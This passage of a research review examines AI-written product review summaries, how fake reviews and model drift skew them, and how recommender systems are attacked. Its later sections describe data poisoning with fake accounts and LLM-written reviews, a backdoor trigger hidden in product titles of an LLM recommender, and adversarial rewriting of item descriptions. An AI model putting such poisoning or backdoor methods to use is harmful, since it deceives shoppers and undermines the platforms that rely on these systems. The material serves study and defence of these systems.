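To find out whether Amazon's summaries show the same pattern, Zhai and Ching collected 16,921 products from the first pages of results for 163 popular search terms on 29 September 2025. They could not see which reviews were fake, so they used three proxies:

- **Amazon as the seller.** Earlier research found that Amazon almost never buys reviews for the products it sells itself, which were about 30% of the sample.
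- **RateBud grades.** RateBud is a commercial website that grades the credibility of a product's reviews from A to F. The researchers treated the 1,888 products with a C or lower as suspicious.
- **Known review buyers.** Earlier studies had identified certain products whose sellers bought reviews.

They then measured coverage, which is the number of times reviewers mentioned the displayed keywords divided by the number of reviews. Coverage was 74% for products with low RateBud grades and 40% for the others. A review that mentions two keywords counts twice, so the share of reviews that mention any displayed keyword may be lower than these figures. Comparing only products in the same category and on the same page of search results reduced the gap from 33 to 22 percentage points.

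Fake reviews probably cannot explain all of that gap. If a fake review mentions m_F keywords on average and an honest one m_A, whatever the product, then two groups of products with fake shares f₁ and f₂ should differ in mentions per review by:

(f₁ − f₂)(m_F − m_A)

The archived reviews in the April draft give m_F − m_A = 0.40 − 0.21 = 0.19. That is the most fakes could add if every review of the low-graded products were fake and every other review honest, and it is less than the 0.22 that remains after the adjustments. A looser rule for matching keywords raises the limit to 0.24, but the low-graded products would still need about 92 percentage points more fakes than the rest to explain the 0.22. Either Amazon's software recognises many more mentions than the researchers' matching does, or honest reviews of these products also concentrate on common themes, perhaps because there is less to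 say about a cheap phone cable than about a coffee machine.

RateBud's grades could also create some of the pattern. The site grades products partly on the quality and authenticity of the review text, along with the seller's reputation, the spread of ratings and the timing of reviews. If RateBud marks a product down because its reviews sound alike, those reviews will share more keywords, whether or not anyone paid for them. Seven in ten of the products the researchers treated as suspicious had a C, which RateBud defines as "good".

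### How much more positive the summaries are

Zhai and Ching asked GPT-4.1 to read each summary paragraph and estimate, from 1 to 5, how good the product would seem to a shopper. They compared products in the same category and on the same page of search results, and adjusted for average rating. Paragraphs for low-graded products scored about 0.09 to 0.11 points higher than those for other products. Paragraphs for products that Amazon sold scored about 0.07 points lower than those for other sellers' products. When they used a smaller model trained to predict review ratings, the gap for low-graded products was larger, about 0.15 to 0.17 points.

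These differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The main estimates are five to nine times their standard errors. But a tenth of a point on a five-point scale is small, and with thousands of products even a tiny difference can be significant. The difference in keyword labels is similarly small. Low-graded products averaged about 0.04 points higher on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For products with eight keywords, that equals changing one label from neutral to positive on every third product.

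A tenth of a point may still matter when products are hard to tell apart. The middle half of the average ratings in the sample lay between 4.3 and 4.6 stars, so a tenth of a point is a third of that range. But shoppers read a paragraph rather than a score, and the study did not test whether they notice the difference in tone.

The extra weight of fake reviews could account for a gap of this size. Suppose a third of a product's reviews are fake and give five stars, while the honest ones average 4.2. Counting the fakes as 37% of the reviews raises the average by only 0.03 stars, about a third of the observed gap. Counting them as 48% raises it by 0.12, enough to explain the whole gap.

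The effect was smallest for the products with the best evidence of bought reviews, which earlier studies had identified. Their paragraphs scored only about 0.03 points higher, and in one version of the analysis the difference was not significant. Zhai and Ching offer two plausible reasons why this test might understate the effect. Amazon had already removed about 36% of the fake reviews by 2023, and the products still on sale in 2025 were probably the better ones. Even so, this result supports the theory less than the RateBud comparison does.

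### The test on expensive products

Products that Amazon sells differ from other sellers' products in many ways besides fake reviews. Amazon chooses what to stock, and its range may include more established brands. To check whether such differences explain the results, Zhai and Ching repeated the comparison for expensive products. Refunding a reviewer costs the seller more when the product is expensive, so expensive products should have fewer fake reviews. If fake reviews cause the gap between Amazon and other sellers, the gap should shrink as prices rise. The gap in sentiment disappeared above $100, and the gap in coverage appeared only among fairly cheap products.

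The disappearance of the gap at high prices is the study's best evidence that fake reviews play a part, because most other explanations do not predict it. But this evidence assumes that sellers of expensive products buy fewer fake reviews, which is less certain than it seems. By He and colleagues' formula, a $200 vacuum cleaner needs no more extra sales to pay for a bought review than a $25 product with the same profit margin. Still, the vacuum cleaner's seller has to advance more money and may find extra sales harder to get. The founder of Fakespot, a service that detected fake reviews, said that the main buyers were sellers of products costing about $15 to $40.

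Buyers may also describe expensive products, such as a $300 appliance, in more detail regardless of who sells them, which would narrow the gap even if the number of fakes stayed the same. The researchers dropped their adjustments for category and search page in this test, so it controls for less than the main comparison.

### Sales after the launch

If the summaries flatter products with fake reviews, those products should have sold better after Amazon introduced the summaries on 14 August 2023. Zhai and Ching used daily sales ranks from 2022 to 2024 to compare how different groups of products changed after the launch. Relative to other products, those with low RateBud grades improved their rank by about 20%, for example from 10,000th to 8,000th place. Products that Amazon sold fell in rank by about 10%. The groups' ranks had not diverged significantly in the six months before the launch,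 so a long-running trend is a less likely explanation.

The result depends on which products count as suspicious. When the researchers counted only products with a grade of D or lower, the estimate reversed: those products ranked about 20% worse after the launch. Few products had such grades, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real improvement of 20%. Still, if fake reviews caused the improvement, it should be at least as large among products with the worst grades, and the data do not show this. The April draft shows the same reversal.

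The timing is also a problem. Fortune reported that the feature was at first available only to some mobile shoppers in the United States, while the RateBud grades date from two years after the launch. A seller who bought many reviews in 2024 could have both a low grade and a better sales rank because of those reviews, even if nobody read the summary. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) uses a model of consumer demand to simulate the Amazon market, and finds that fake reviews shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. This result does not depend on an AI summary.

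Another check produced an implausibly large effect. Several sellers can offer the same product on one Amazon page, so Zhai and Ching measured how much of the time Amazon was the featured seller. By this measure, a product that Amazon always sold lost about 70% in rank after the launch compared with one that it never sold. In the April draft, the figure falls to about 47%. Summaries that differ by a tenth of a point are unlikely to have changed sales that much, so something else probably affected Amazon's products during this period.

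Both versions of the study are working papers. The evidence that fake reviews mention common themes more often is fairly consistent, and Amazon's summaries are slightly more positive for suspicious products. The evidence that the summaries increased those products' sales is much weaker.

### When a few complaints dominate

Some sellers complain of the opposite problem. One, whose product had a 4.6-star rating, said that Amazon's summary overemphasized a few low-star reviews and repeated the wording of an old, especially harsh one. The seller blamed the summary for a sharp fall in sales. This is an anecdote from a seller with a stake in the matter, and there is no independent evidence of what caused the fall.

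The complaint is still compatible with a summary built from themes. Customers rarely mention a vacuum cleaner's hose unless it breaks. If 14 of 400 reviews mention the hose and 11 of those complain, the label for "hose" will be negative, even though fewer than 3% of reviewers complained about it. Amazon does display themes this rare. Zhai and Ching found that among products Amazon did not sell itself, an average of only 3.4% of reviews mentioned the least common keyword displayed.

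## What a language model changes when it reads reviews directly

Unlike Amazon, Hepsiburada lets one language model choose both the topics and the wording of a summary. *SUMFORU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) describes a similar research system, in which a small model reads up to 50 Amazon reviews and a short description of the shopper, then writes a personal summary and rates from 1 to 10 how well the product suits that shopper.

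When a model reads reviews directly, no separate step counts how many customers made each point. The model receives the reviews as one long text, and it may give a sentence to one vivid complaint while leaving out something that 20 customers mentioned. Fake reviews might gain weight because they resemble each other, as Zhai and Ching argue for themes, or lose it because the model merges them into a single point. To find out which happens, researchers first need to know how much summaries differ from the reviews when all the reviews are honest.

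### Changes in sentiment

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured this drift in six models. They gave each model one text at a time, either an Amazon electronics review or a transcript of a news interview, and asked for a summary. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled the text and the summary as positive, neutral or negative. A framing change is a pair with different labels, so for n texts:

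framing change rate = (number of pairs with different labels) / n

The average rate was 26.42%. The table shows the rate for each model. Its figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and from the researchers' replies to peer reviewers. The last column shows a different effect, the tendency to follow the opening of a review.

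| Model | Framing change, product reviews | Framing change, news interviews | Summary favours the opening, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% | 11.8% |

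*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the study, applies the combined figure to reviews, but the rate for reviews alone is 22.4%. All six models are small or old by current standards. The two newest, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the framing more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, so newer models don't necessarily do better. The results are weak evidence about the much larger models that a shop could use today.

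Most of the changes did not make the product look better. In the earlier version, which covers the first four models, the most common change was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

Some of the changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's rating fell in the same category as the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If its errors on reviews and summaries were independent, about 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 15% of review-summary pairs would get different labels even if every summary were perfect. That is close to the rates of change for GPT-3.5-turbo and both Llama models. The true error is probably smaller, because GPT-4o-mini may well mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, and because some customers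 give stars that do not match what they wrote.

A summary can also be reasonable when its label differs from the review's. One customer liked a tablet's apps and wallpaper but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but gave a negative label to the summary, which ended with the return. Many readers would say the summary reflected the customer's verdict correctly. A peer reviewer objected that the study had no comparison with summaries written by people, and the researchers agreed that they could not tell whether models do worse than people.

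The choice of reviews also limits the result. The earlier version describes a random sample of 1,000, but Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that they used the 1,000 longest reviews that fit within the models' limits, because they expected models to favour the opening more in long texts. These reviews averaged well over a thousand words, compared with about 45 for the ordinary Amazon reviews in Zhai and Ching's archive. Long reviews have more room for mixed opinions, so the rate may be lower for typical reviews. Each summary also covered only one review, so the study doesn't show how a model weighs customers who disagree.

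### A separate test on news

The paper also reports that models "hallucinated" in 60.33% of cases. This figure comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news items were true and did not summarise any reviews. The researchers collected 2,801 political news descriptions published after the models' training data ended and made a copy of each with its meaning reversed. In the earlier version, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini failed to recognise 25%, 65% and 91% of the real items as true, which averages 60.33%. The headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* nevertheless puts the 60% rate beside the finding about shoppers.

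### What a changed summary does to buyers

To test the effect on purchases, Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people and showed them either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The study used only cases where a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. People who read the summaries chose to buy about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

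The paper describes the first result as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Judging by the statistical test, the 70 participants made several hundred decisions. The test treats these as independent, but one person's choices tend to be similar, so it probably overstates the certainty. A gap this large would be hard to explain by chance alone, but the purchases were hypothetical.

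The average effect on ordinary shoppers would be much smaller, because the experiment used only summaries that had turned positive. If about 4% of summaries turn positive and each raises the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average increase is 0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 points. Summaries that make praise sound neutral could cancel some or all of that increase. The experiment is better evidence that shoppers follow a summary's tone when they haven't read the review behind it. They would presumably do the same if the positive tone came from fake reviews, though the experiment used none.

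### Summaries on a live site

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) found a stronger positive tendency on TripAdvisor. They compared the AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews from the previous year. On a scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. If that pattern holds for other products, summaries would be more inflated for products with few reviews, where a few fakes also make up a large share of the input.

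Their scoring method could create part of the gap. They used VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative values of words in a text and converts the total x into a score:

x / √(x² + 15)

A review with a total of 4 scores 0.72, and a summary with a total of 10 scores 0.93. A summary that has several compliments in a few lines can therefore score higher than the average review without exaggerating any of them. A fairer comparison would use human-written summaries of the same reviews. The study also doesn't establish whether TripAdvisor's model reads the reviews directly or works from extracted themes.

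### Different summaries of the same text

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it can write different summaries of the same text. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* by giving three models identical instructions and settings each time. "Zero-shot" means the models saw no example summaries first. The study covers three kinds of document and more than 28,000 summaries.

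In one example, a Llama model summarised a single news article 100 times. The researchers scored each summary by how closely its meaning matched a reference summary, and the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. They define the stability of a model on a document as 1 minus the largest difference between any two scores:

stability = 1 − max |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For this article, stability is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The measure depends on the two most extreme summaries, so it tends to fall as a model writes more summaries. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of summaries from each model. The measure can also miss differences, because two summaries that omit different facts may get the same score. The three models differed significantly in how much their summaries varied.

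A shop that stores its summaries shows every visitor the same one of these possible versions until the next update. If half of the model's attempts include the false claim that the vacuum cleaner's battery lasts two hours, whether shoppers see it for the next few weeks depends on chance. Summarizing only a random sample of the reviews adds more variation. A sample of 50 of the vacuum cleaner's reviews contains five arranged ones on average, but about one sample in ten contains eight or more, which raises their share from 10% to at least 16%.

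Random variation also complicates tests of manipulation. If researchers add ten fake reviews and the summary becomes more positive, the change might be due to chance. They have to generate many summaries with the fake reviews and many without them, then compare the two groups.

### The order of the text

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries follow the opening of a review too closely. They split each review into three equal parts and used software to score how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the opening than for the middle. Across reviews and interviews, 10.12% of summaries met this definition. Customers often put their verdict first, so some of these summaries may resemble the opening because it contains the main point.

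In a more direct test, the researchers shuffled the sentences of each review before Llama-3-8B summarised it. The rate of framing changes rose from 14.5% to 21.2%, and the share of summaries that favoured the opening rose from 7.0% to 11.5%. Sentence order clearly affected the output, but shuffling also damages the meaning of a review, for example by separating "I still enjoy it" from the complaint it qualifies, so these figures do not isolate the effect of position.

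Whole reviews are easier to rearrange, because each makes sense by itself. If a model gives the first few reviews extra weight, sellers could also influence the summary through the shop's sorting rule. Buying "helpful" votes might both get a fake review into the sample and move it to the top. The sentence test makes this plausible but doesn't measure it.

### Reversed claims in academic reviews

*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that gives deliberately false statements to models that help assess scientific papers. The benchmark contains 240 papers from 17 fields, along with human reviewers' comments. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn strengths in the comments into weaknesses and vice versa, so that "The paper is clearly written" became "the paper is unclear", and people checked the new wording. A model then had to decide whether the paper had the strength or weakness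 described. The researchers included this test because language models tend to agree with what people tell them.

In MMReview, a model can check a comment against the paper, whereas a model summarising reviews of a vacuum cleaner has only other people's descriptions of it. Doing well on MMReview would therefore not show that a model can recognise a false claim about the vacuum cleaner's battery. A poor result would be more informative, because a model that accepts a false comment when it can check the evidence is unlikely to do better when it cannot.

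MMReview also asks the model to judge a specific claim, which may make it more likely to question that claim, while a request for a summary gives it no reason to doubt the reviews. Opinions about papers are harder to classify as false than claims about a battery's running time, because experts can disagree about whether a paper is clear.

Another MMReview task is closer to product reviews. The model reads several human reviews of a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. It is told to consider the reviews' quality and consistency instead of averaging their scores. The benchmark's reviews are genuine, but replacing one, two or three of them with reversed versions would show how many false reviews it takes to change the recommendation.

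### Why quality scores miss fake reviews

Like Hepsiburada's factuality test, several of Feng and Jiang's scores compare a summary only with the reviews the model read. Some measure how similar the wording is, and others come from separate language models that rate the summary's "grounding", meaning its faithfulness to the reviews. Three people also judged summaries for ten shoppers and gave the best ones 4.79 out of 5 for "factual trustworthiness". They had read the reviews but had no products to test, so they could judge only whether a summary matched the reviews.

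The wrong summary can get a higher score on such measures. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's reviews make five common points: it is powerful, light, easy to empty, noisy, and runs for two hours on one charge. All are true except the two-hour run time. Precision is the fraction of a summary's claims that the reviews support. Coverage is the fraction of the reviews' common points that the summary includes.

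| Summary | Precision | Coverage | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats all five points | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Leaves out the battery | 4/4 | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| Gives the true running time of 30 minutes, which no review mentions | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The summary with the false claim gets the best scores, and the one with the most accurate information about the vacuum cleaner gets the worst. If some honest reviews mention the 30 minutes, the last summary gets full precision too. But the false claim still counts as correct, because precision only requires support somewhere in the reviews.

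AlignScore, the measure of factual agreement that Bhatnagar and colleagues use, has a similar weakness. It divides the source into chunks and scores each summary sentence by the chunk that best supports it, so one fake review among 400 can be enough for a claim to count as supported. The measure is also poorly suited to checking phrases such as "most customers", which depend on how many reviews agree.

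Feng and Jiang use one measure that checks the model's output against information outside the text it reads. They give the model only reviews posted before a particular shopper's own review, then compare its suitability score with that shopper's true score, presumably taken from the shopper's rating. Training reduced the average error from 1.24 to 1.08 points. If the shopper is honest, misleading praise in the earlier reviews should make the prediction less accurate. However, an average over many products could still hide large errors on the few with many fake reviews.

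Cleaning the reviews beforehand may also change the balance. Feng and Jiang remove reviews of fewer than five words, along with positive reviews that have no "helpful" votes. The second rule probably removes some fakes, but it also removes honest praise while keeping complaints that have no votes. Bought reviews would still pass if they were long enough and had a few bought votes.

### Adding fake reviews one step at a time

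None of these studies adds a known number of fake reviews to the input and measures how the summary changes as that number rises. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that they have not established how much alteration it takes to change buyers' decisions.

A suitable experiment could use 50 products with laboratory-measured properties, such as battery life. Volunteers would review the products, because reviews from a shop may already include fakes. Each summary would draw on 100 reviews. The researchers would replace 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 of these with fakes of similar length that all make the same false claim. For each product and each number of fakes, the model would write ten summaries, with the reviews in a new random order each time. That makes 3,000 summaries, about a tenth of the number in Bhatnagar and colleagues' study.

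The main result would be a curve p(ε), the fraction of summaries that repeat the false claim when the contamination share is ε. If p(0.05) were 0.6, a seller would need only five reviews in 100 for the claim to appear in most summaries. With 500 summaries at each share, the standard error would be at most √(0.25/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points if the summaries were independent. In practice it would be somewhat larger because summaries of the same product resemble each other.

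Replacing ten separately written fakes with ten copies of one would measure the effect of duplication, and putting all the fakes first or last would measure the effect of order. The experiment would also need a version with genuine five-star reviews in place of the fakes, since any extra praise can make a summary more positive. The researchers could also show shoppers a random selection of the summaries at each share of fakes, including ones that barely changed, and record how many chose to buy.

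## Poisoned training data and rewritten item descriptions in recommender systems

Researchers routinely test recommender systems by adding a known number of fakes and measuring the change, an experiment that is missing for review summaries. The fakes are usually whole customer accounts, because a recommender learns from what each customer bought and rated across many products.

### Fake accounts that resemble real customers

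Collaborative filtering recommends products that similar customers liked. In its simplest form, the software finds the accounts whose past ratings are closest to the user's and averages their ratings of a product the user has not tried. In the invented example in the table, Dana has rated a kettle, a lamp and a fan. Her distance from another account is the sum of the differences between their ratings of those products.

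| Account | Kettle | Lamp | Fan | Vacuum cleaner | Distance from Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? | |
| Buyer 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Buyer 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Buyer 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Buyer 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If the software uses the three closest accounts, it predicts from the honest buyers' ratings that Dana would rate the vacuum cleaner (2 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.3. After the seller adds the two fake accounts, the three closest are Buyer 1 and the fakes, and the prediction rises to (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4.0. The plain average over all accounts rises only from 2.75 to 3.5. The fakes distort the personal prediction more because they also push two honest buyers out of the three closest accounts.

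The attacker does not need to know anything about Dana. Yang, Li and colleagues describe the usual attack in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025). A fake account, or profile, gives the target product a high rating and also rates some filler products so that it looks like an ordinary customer's account. The filler products can be chosen at random. In a "bandwagon" attack, the account also rates bestsellers. Many customers have rated these products, so the account resembles more of the real ones.

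Many later recommenders do not compare accounts directly. During training they learn a list of numbers for each user, p_u, and for each product, q_i, and they predict the user's interest from how well the two lists match:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Suppose many fake accounts like a bestselling kettle and the vacuum cleaner. To fit those accounts, training moves the vacuum cleaner's numbers closer to the kettle's, which raises the vacuum cleaner's score for real customers who like the kettle. Yang and colleagues note that random and bandwagon profiles work mainly on older recommenders and are easy to detect because the profiles vary so little.

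The refunded buyers whom sellers recruit on Facebook would suit this purpose better than invented profiles, because their other purchases are real and already resemble those of other customers. However, He and colleagues did not measure how these buyers affect personalized recommendations.

### Adding review text to the fake accounts

Some recommenders also train on the text of reviews, which helps with products that have few ratings. Yang and colleagues built an attack called RAGAN, in which each fake account has both ratings and written reviews. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the reviews from product information and some genuine reviews with the same star rating. The researchers then adjusted the fake accounts using two models of their own: a practice recommender, to see how far the target product rose, and a detector, to see whether the fakes could be recognised. They assumed an attacker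 who can open accounts and see public ratings and reviews but does not know which recommender the shop uses.

They tested RAGAN on Amazon reviews of musical instruments (1,429 users and 900 products) and car products (2,928 users and 1,835 products), and on a sample of Yelp reviews (1,599 users and 1,318 businesses). The table shows how many real users had the target among their top ten recommendations from DeepCoNN, a 2017 recommender that uses review text.

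| Fake accounts per 100 real users | Musical instruments | Car products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| 3 | 56% | 46% | 26% |

For musical instruments, the smallest attack used about seven fake accounts and put the product in front of a third of the users. Another 36 accounts raised this to 56%. A filter that caught 80% of the fakes in the largest attack would leave about 0.6 fake accounts per 100 real users. Judging by the table, the attack would then keep more than half of its effect on musical instruments and about a third on Yelp.

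It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the text. When Gemini wrote the reviews without seeing genuine examples, the product reached 41% of DeepCoNN's musical-instrument users instead of 56%. But the same change also lowered the result for LightGCN from 26% to 20%, even though LightGCN uses only ratings. Reviews can affect LightGCN indirectly, by influencing the practice recommender and so changing the ratings that the attacker ends up using. Better reviews therefore seem to help partly by improving the fake ratings.

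On the three recommenders that use only ratings, RAGAN put the target item in the top ten recommendations for 13% to 63% of users, compared with 1% to 26% for random profiles. The published results don't include these recommenders' performance without an attack, so the increase is unknown.

Yang and colleagues also put every fake account into the training data without first testing it against a platform's filter. They had checked that the reviews read fluently and that the accounts resembled real ones in their detector's numerical representation.

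### A trigger hidden in the title

Unlike RAGAN, which promotes one chosen product, a backdoor can promote any product whose title contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a few odd characters, a word or a whole sentence. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) planted backdoors in LLaRA, an LLM-based recommender that combines product titles with numerical data from a conventional recommender.

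Each training example for LLaRA consists of a user's history, a list of candidate products and the product that the user chose. In a poisoned example, the history belongs to a fake user, who either clicked on random products or copied a real user, and the chosen product has the trigger in its title. If there are n clean examples and the attacker adds m poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is:

m / (n + m)

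Ning and colleagues set this rate at 1%. Such a small share is probably enough because no real user in the data sees a product with the trigger and chooses something else, so the model can learn to pick products with the trigger without getting any clean example wrong.

The researchers used data on music (LastFM), films (MovieLens) and video games (Steam). For each test user, they added the trigger to the title of one randomly chosen candidate and counted how often the model recommended it. A model trained on clean data picked the marked item in 0% to 7% of tests that used odd characters as the trigger. After poisoning, the model picked it in 96% to 100% of tests. Triggers made of words or sentences worked as well as odd characters.

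When no title contained the trigger, the poisoned model's first choice was right about as often as before. In the version whose trigger was odd characters at the end of a title, this accuracy rose from 48% to 50% for music and from 41% to 47% for films. The percentages imply test sets of only about 120 and 95 users, so these small gains may be due to chance. Ning and colleagues also attacked a second recommender, TALLRec, but they poisoned one of its 16 training examples, or 6% of the data, so its success is little evidence of whether poisoning a much smaller share would work.

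An employee with access to the training data could plant a trigger and sell it to retailers. Ning and colleagues also point to companies that outsource training or build on open models. An outside seller would need products with editable titles and enough fake users to supply 1% of the examples. For a shop that trains on 100 million purchases, that would be about a million fake purchases, unless a much smaller share also works.

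### Rewriting the text a trained model reads

*Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that alter item text without changing the trained model. The researchers changed the titles of 10% of the products in three Amazon categories. The table shows the results for RecFormer, a recommender that represents users by the titles of products in their history. Exposure is the average percentage of users who had an altered product among their top 50 recommendations.

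| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Positive words added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 to sound attractive | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| A few words replaced, guided by the recommender's scores | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

The last method, TextFooler, increased exposure five- to sixfold. It swaps words for near-synonyms and checks the recommender's output to see which swaps help. This took 84 to 104 queries per title on average, and the final titles differed from the originals by three or four words.

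Zhang and colleagues write that even simple word insertion increases exposure to some extent, but in their own results it lowered exposure in two categories and made no difference in the third. Wording that sounds attractive to a person does not reliably raise a product's score. Most of the gain came from finding words that this particular model scored highly, and an ordinary seller cannot see those scores.

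Fake accounts had almost no effect on RecFormer. Four kinds of fake-profile attack left exposure for beauty products at 0.40% to 0.43%, slightly below the 0.45% measured without an attack. RecFormer relies mainly on product text, so extra ratings change little. Relying on text can therefore protect a recommender against fake profiles, but it can also make the recommender vulnerable to rewritten product descriptions.

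Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that convert product descriptions into numbers and combine them with data on users and products. They rewrote the descriptions of 1% of the products, using a small language model trained to write natural-sounding text and to raise the product's predicted score above that of each user's current favourite. An attacker with full access can use the recommender itself for this training, while one with limited access first trains a copy that imitates the recommender's scores. The table gives the results for Amazon books with OPT, the more effective of two text generators in most tests.

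| Recommender | Average rank: original | Limited access | Full access | Share of top-20 places: original | Limited access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 385 | 366 | 11% | 55% | 56% |
| AMR | 549 | 529 | 497 | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| UniSRec | 552 | 457 | 395 | 9% | 15% | 18% |
| FDSA | 550 | 540 | 515 | 10% | 10% | 13% |

HybridMF was also vulnerable in other categories. With limited access, the average rank improved from 872 to 727 for electronics and from 118 to 92 for films.

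The target books' share of top-20 places would probably be lower in a full catalogue. Random books from a catalogue of about 10,000 should have an average rank near 5,000, so ranks near 550 suggest the researchers ranked them within a sample of about 1,100. The 100 or so target books would then make up 9% of the candidates, which matches their original share of the top places. They would make up 1% of all 10,000 books, so filling half of the top places would be harder.

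With AMR, full access moved the books up 52 places on average but did not increase their share of the top 20. Oh and colleagues suggest that AMR is more robust because its training includes deliberately altered text features, and that FDSA is more robust because it depends more on product ID numbers than on text.

As with titles, asking a general model for a rewrite without feedback from the recommender gave inconsistent results. GPT-4's rewrites worsened the average rank of books in HybridMF from 543 to 579, but improved that of electronics from 872 to 761.

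Oh and colleagues found invented details in some of the new descriptions and argue that accuracy matters less to an attacker than a higher rank. Five people compared 100 sets of descriptions and judged the attack's version the most realistic 32 times and a simpler model's version 9 times, which apparently leaves 59 for the original. A seller whose listing falsely promises a two-hour battery may later get returns and one-star reviews, which these tests do not measure.

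### Why overall accuracy hardly changes

Researchers call these attacks stealthy partly because the recommender's overall accuracy stays almost the same. For HybridMF on Amazon books, Oh and colleagues report a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.76821 stars without the attack and 0.76816 with it. The measure is:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

The attack raised the average predicted rating of the target books by 0.14 stars, from 4.26 to 4.40. If 1% of the test ratings concern those books, and the original predictions for them were right on average, the mean squared error over all ratings grows by 0.01 × 0.14² ≈ 0.0002, and the RMSE by about 0.0001. This increase is far too small to notice, even if the target books take many of the top places.

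Measures based on ranked lists have the same weakness. Suppose an attack puts the vacuum cleaner in tenth place for 5% of users, pushing one other product out of each of their top tens. If 2% of those users would have bought the product that was pushed out, the share of lists containing the product the user would have bought falls by 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percentage points. Measured accuracy barely changes, even though the seller reaches one customer in 20.

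Accuracy tests are even less likely to reveal a backdoor, because ordinary titles do not contain the trigger. To notice either kind of attack, a shop would have to track individual products' exposure and investigate unexplained jumps.

### Recommenders that retrieve descriptions first

A large shop's whole catalogue cannot fit into a language model's input, so in a retrieval-based recommender, software first selects products whose descriptions match the user's profile, and a language model then ranks them. A rewritten product description can influence both steps, much as a planted web page can influence a search assistant.

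Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) tested rewritten film descriptions on a small MovieLens dataset in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*. The attacker supplied the descriptions and changed up to 10% of the words. Some edits added emotional language, some borrowed phrases from other films, and some did both. The system retrieved 50 films and recommended 20.

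Nazary and colleagues' results are much more mixed than their conclusion that small edits can effectively promote or demote a film. With OpenAI's model, the average rank of unpopular films improved in eight of nine comparisons, and the combined edits raised it from 7.0 to 4.7 in one version of the final list. With the open-source model Sentence Transformer, eight of nine attempts made the rank worse, in one case from 21 to 33 among the retrieved films. Attempts to demote popular films instead moved them up in 16 of 18 comparisons.

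Average rank is also a poor measure here. Most users' lists probably do not contain a given unpopular film, so the average seems to cover only the lists that do. If an edit puts the film near the bottom of many more lists, its average rank gets worse even though its exposure rises. One attack produced an average rank of exactly 1.00, which suggests that the films appeared in very few lists.

Overall accuracy also fell more than in the other studies. When OpenAI's model ranked unpopular films for user profiles that a language model had written, recall (the share of relevant films that reached the final list) dropped from 9.4% to between 7.4% and 8.3%.

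### When the attacker knows neither the model nor the prompt

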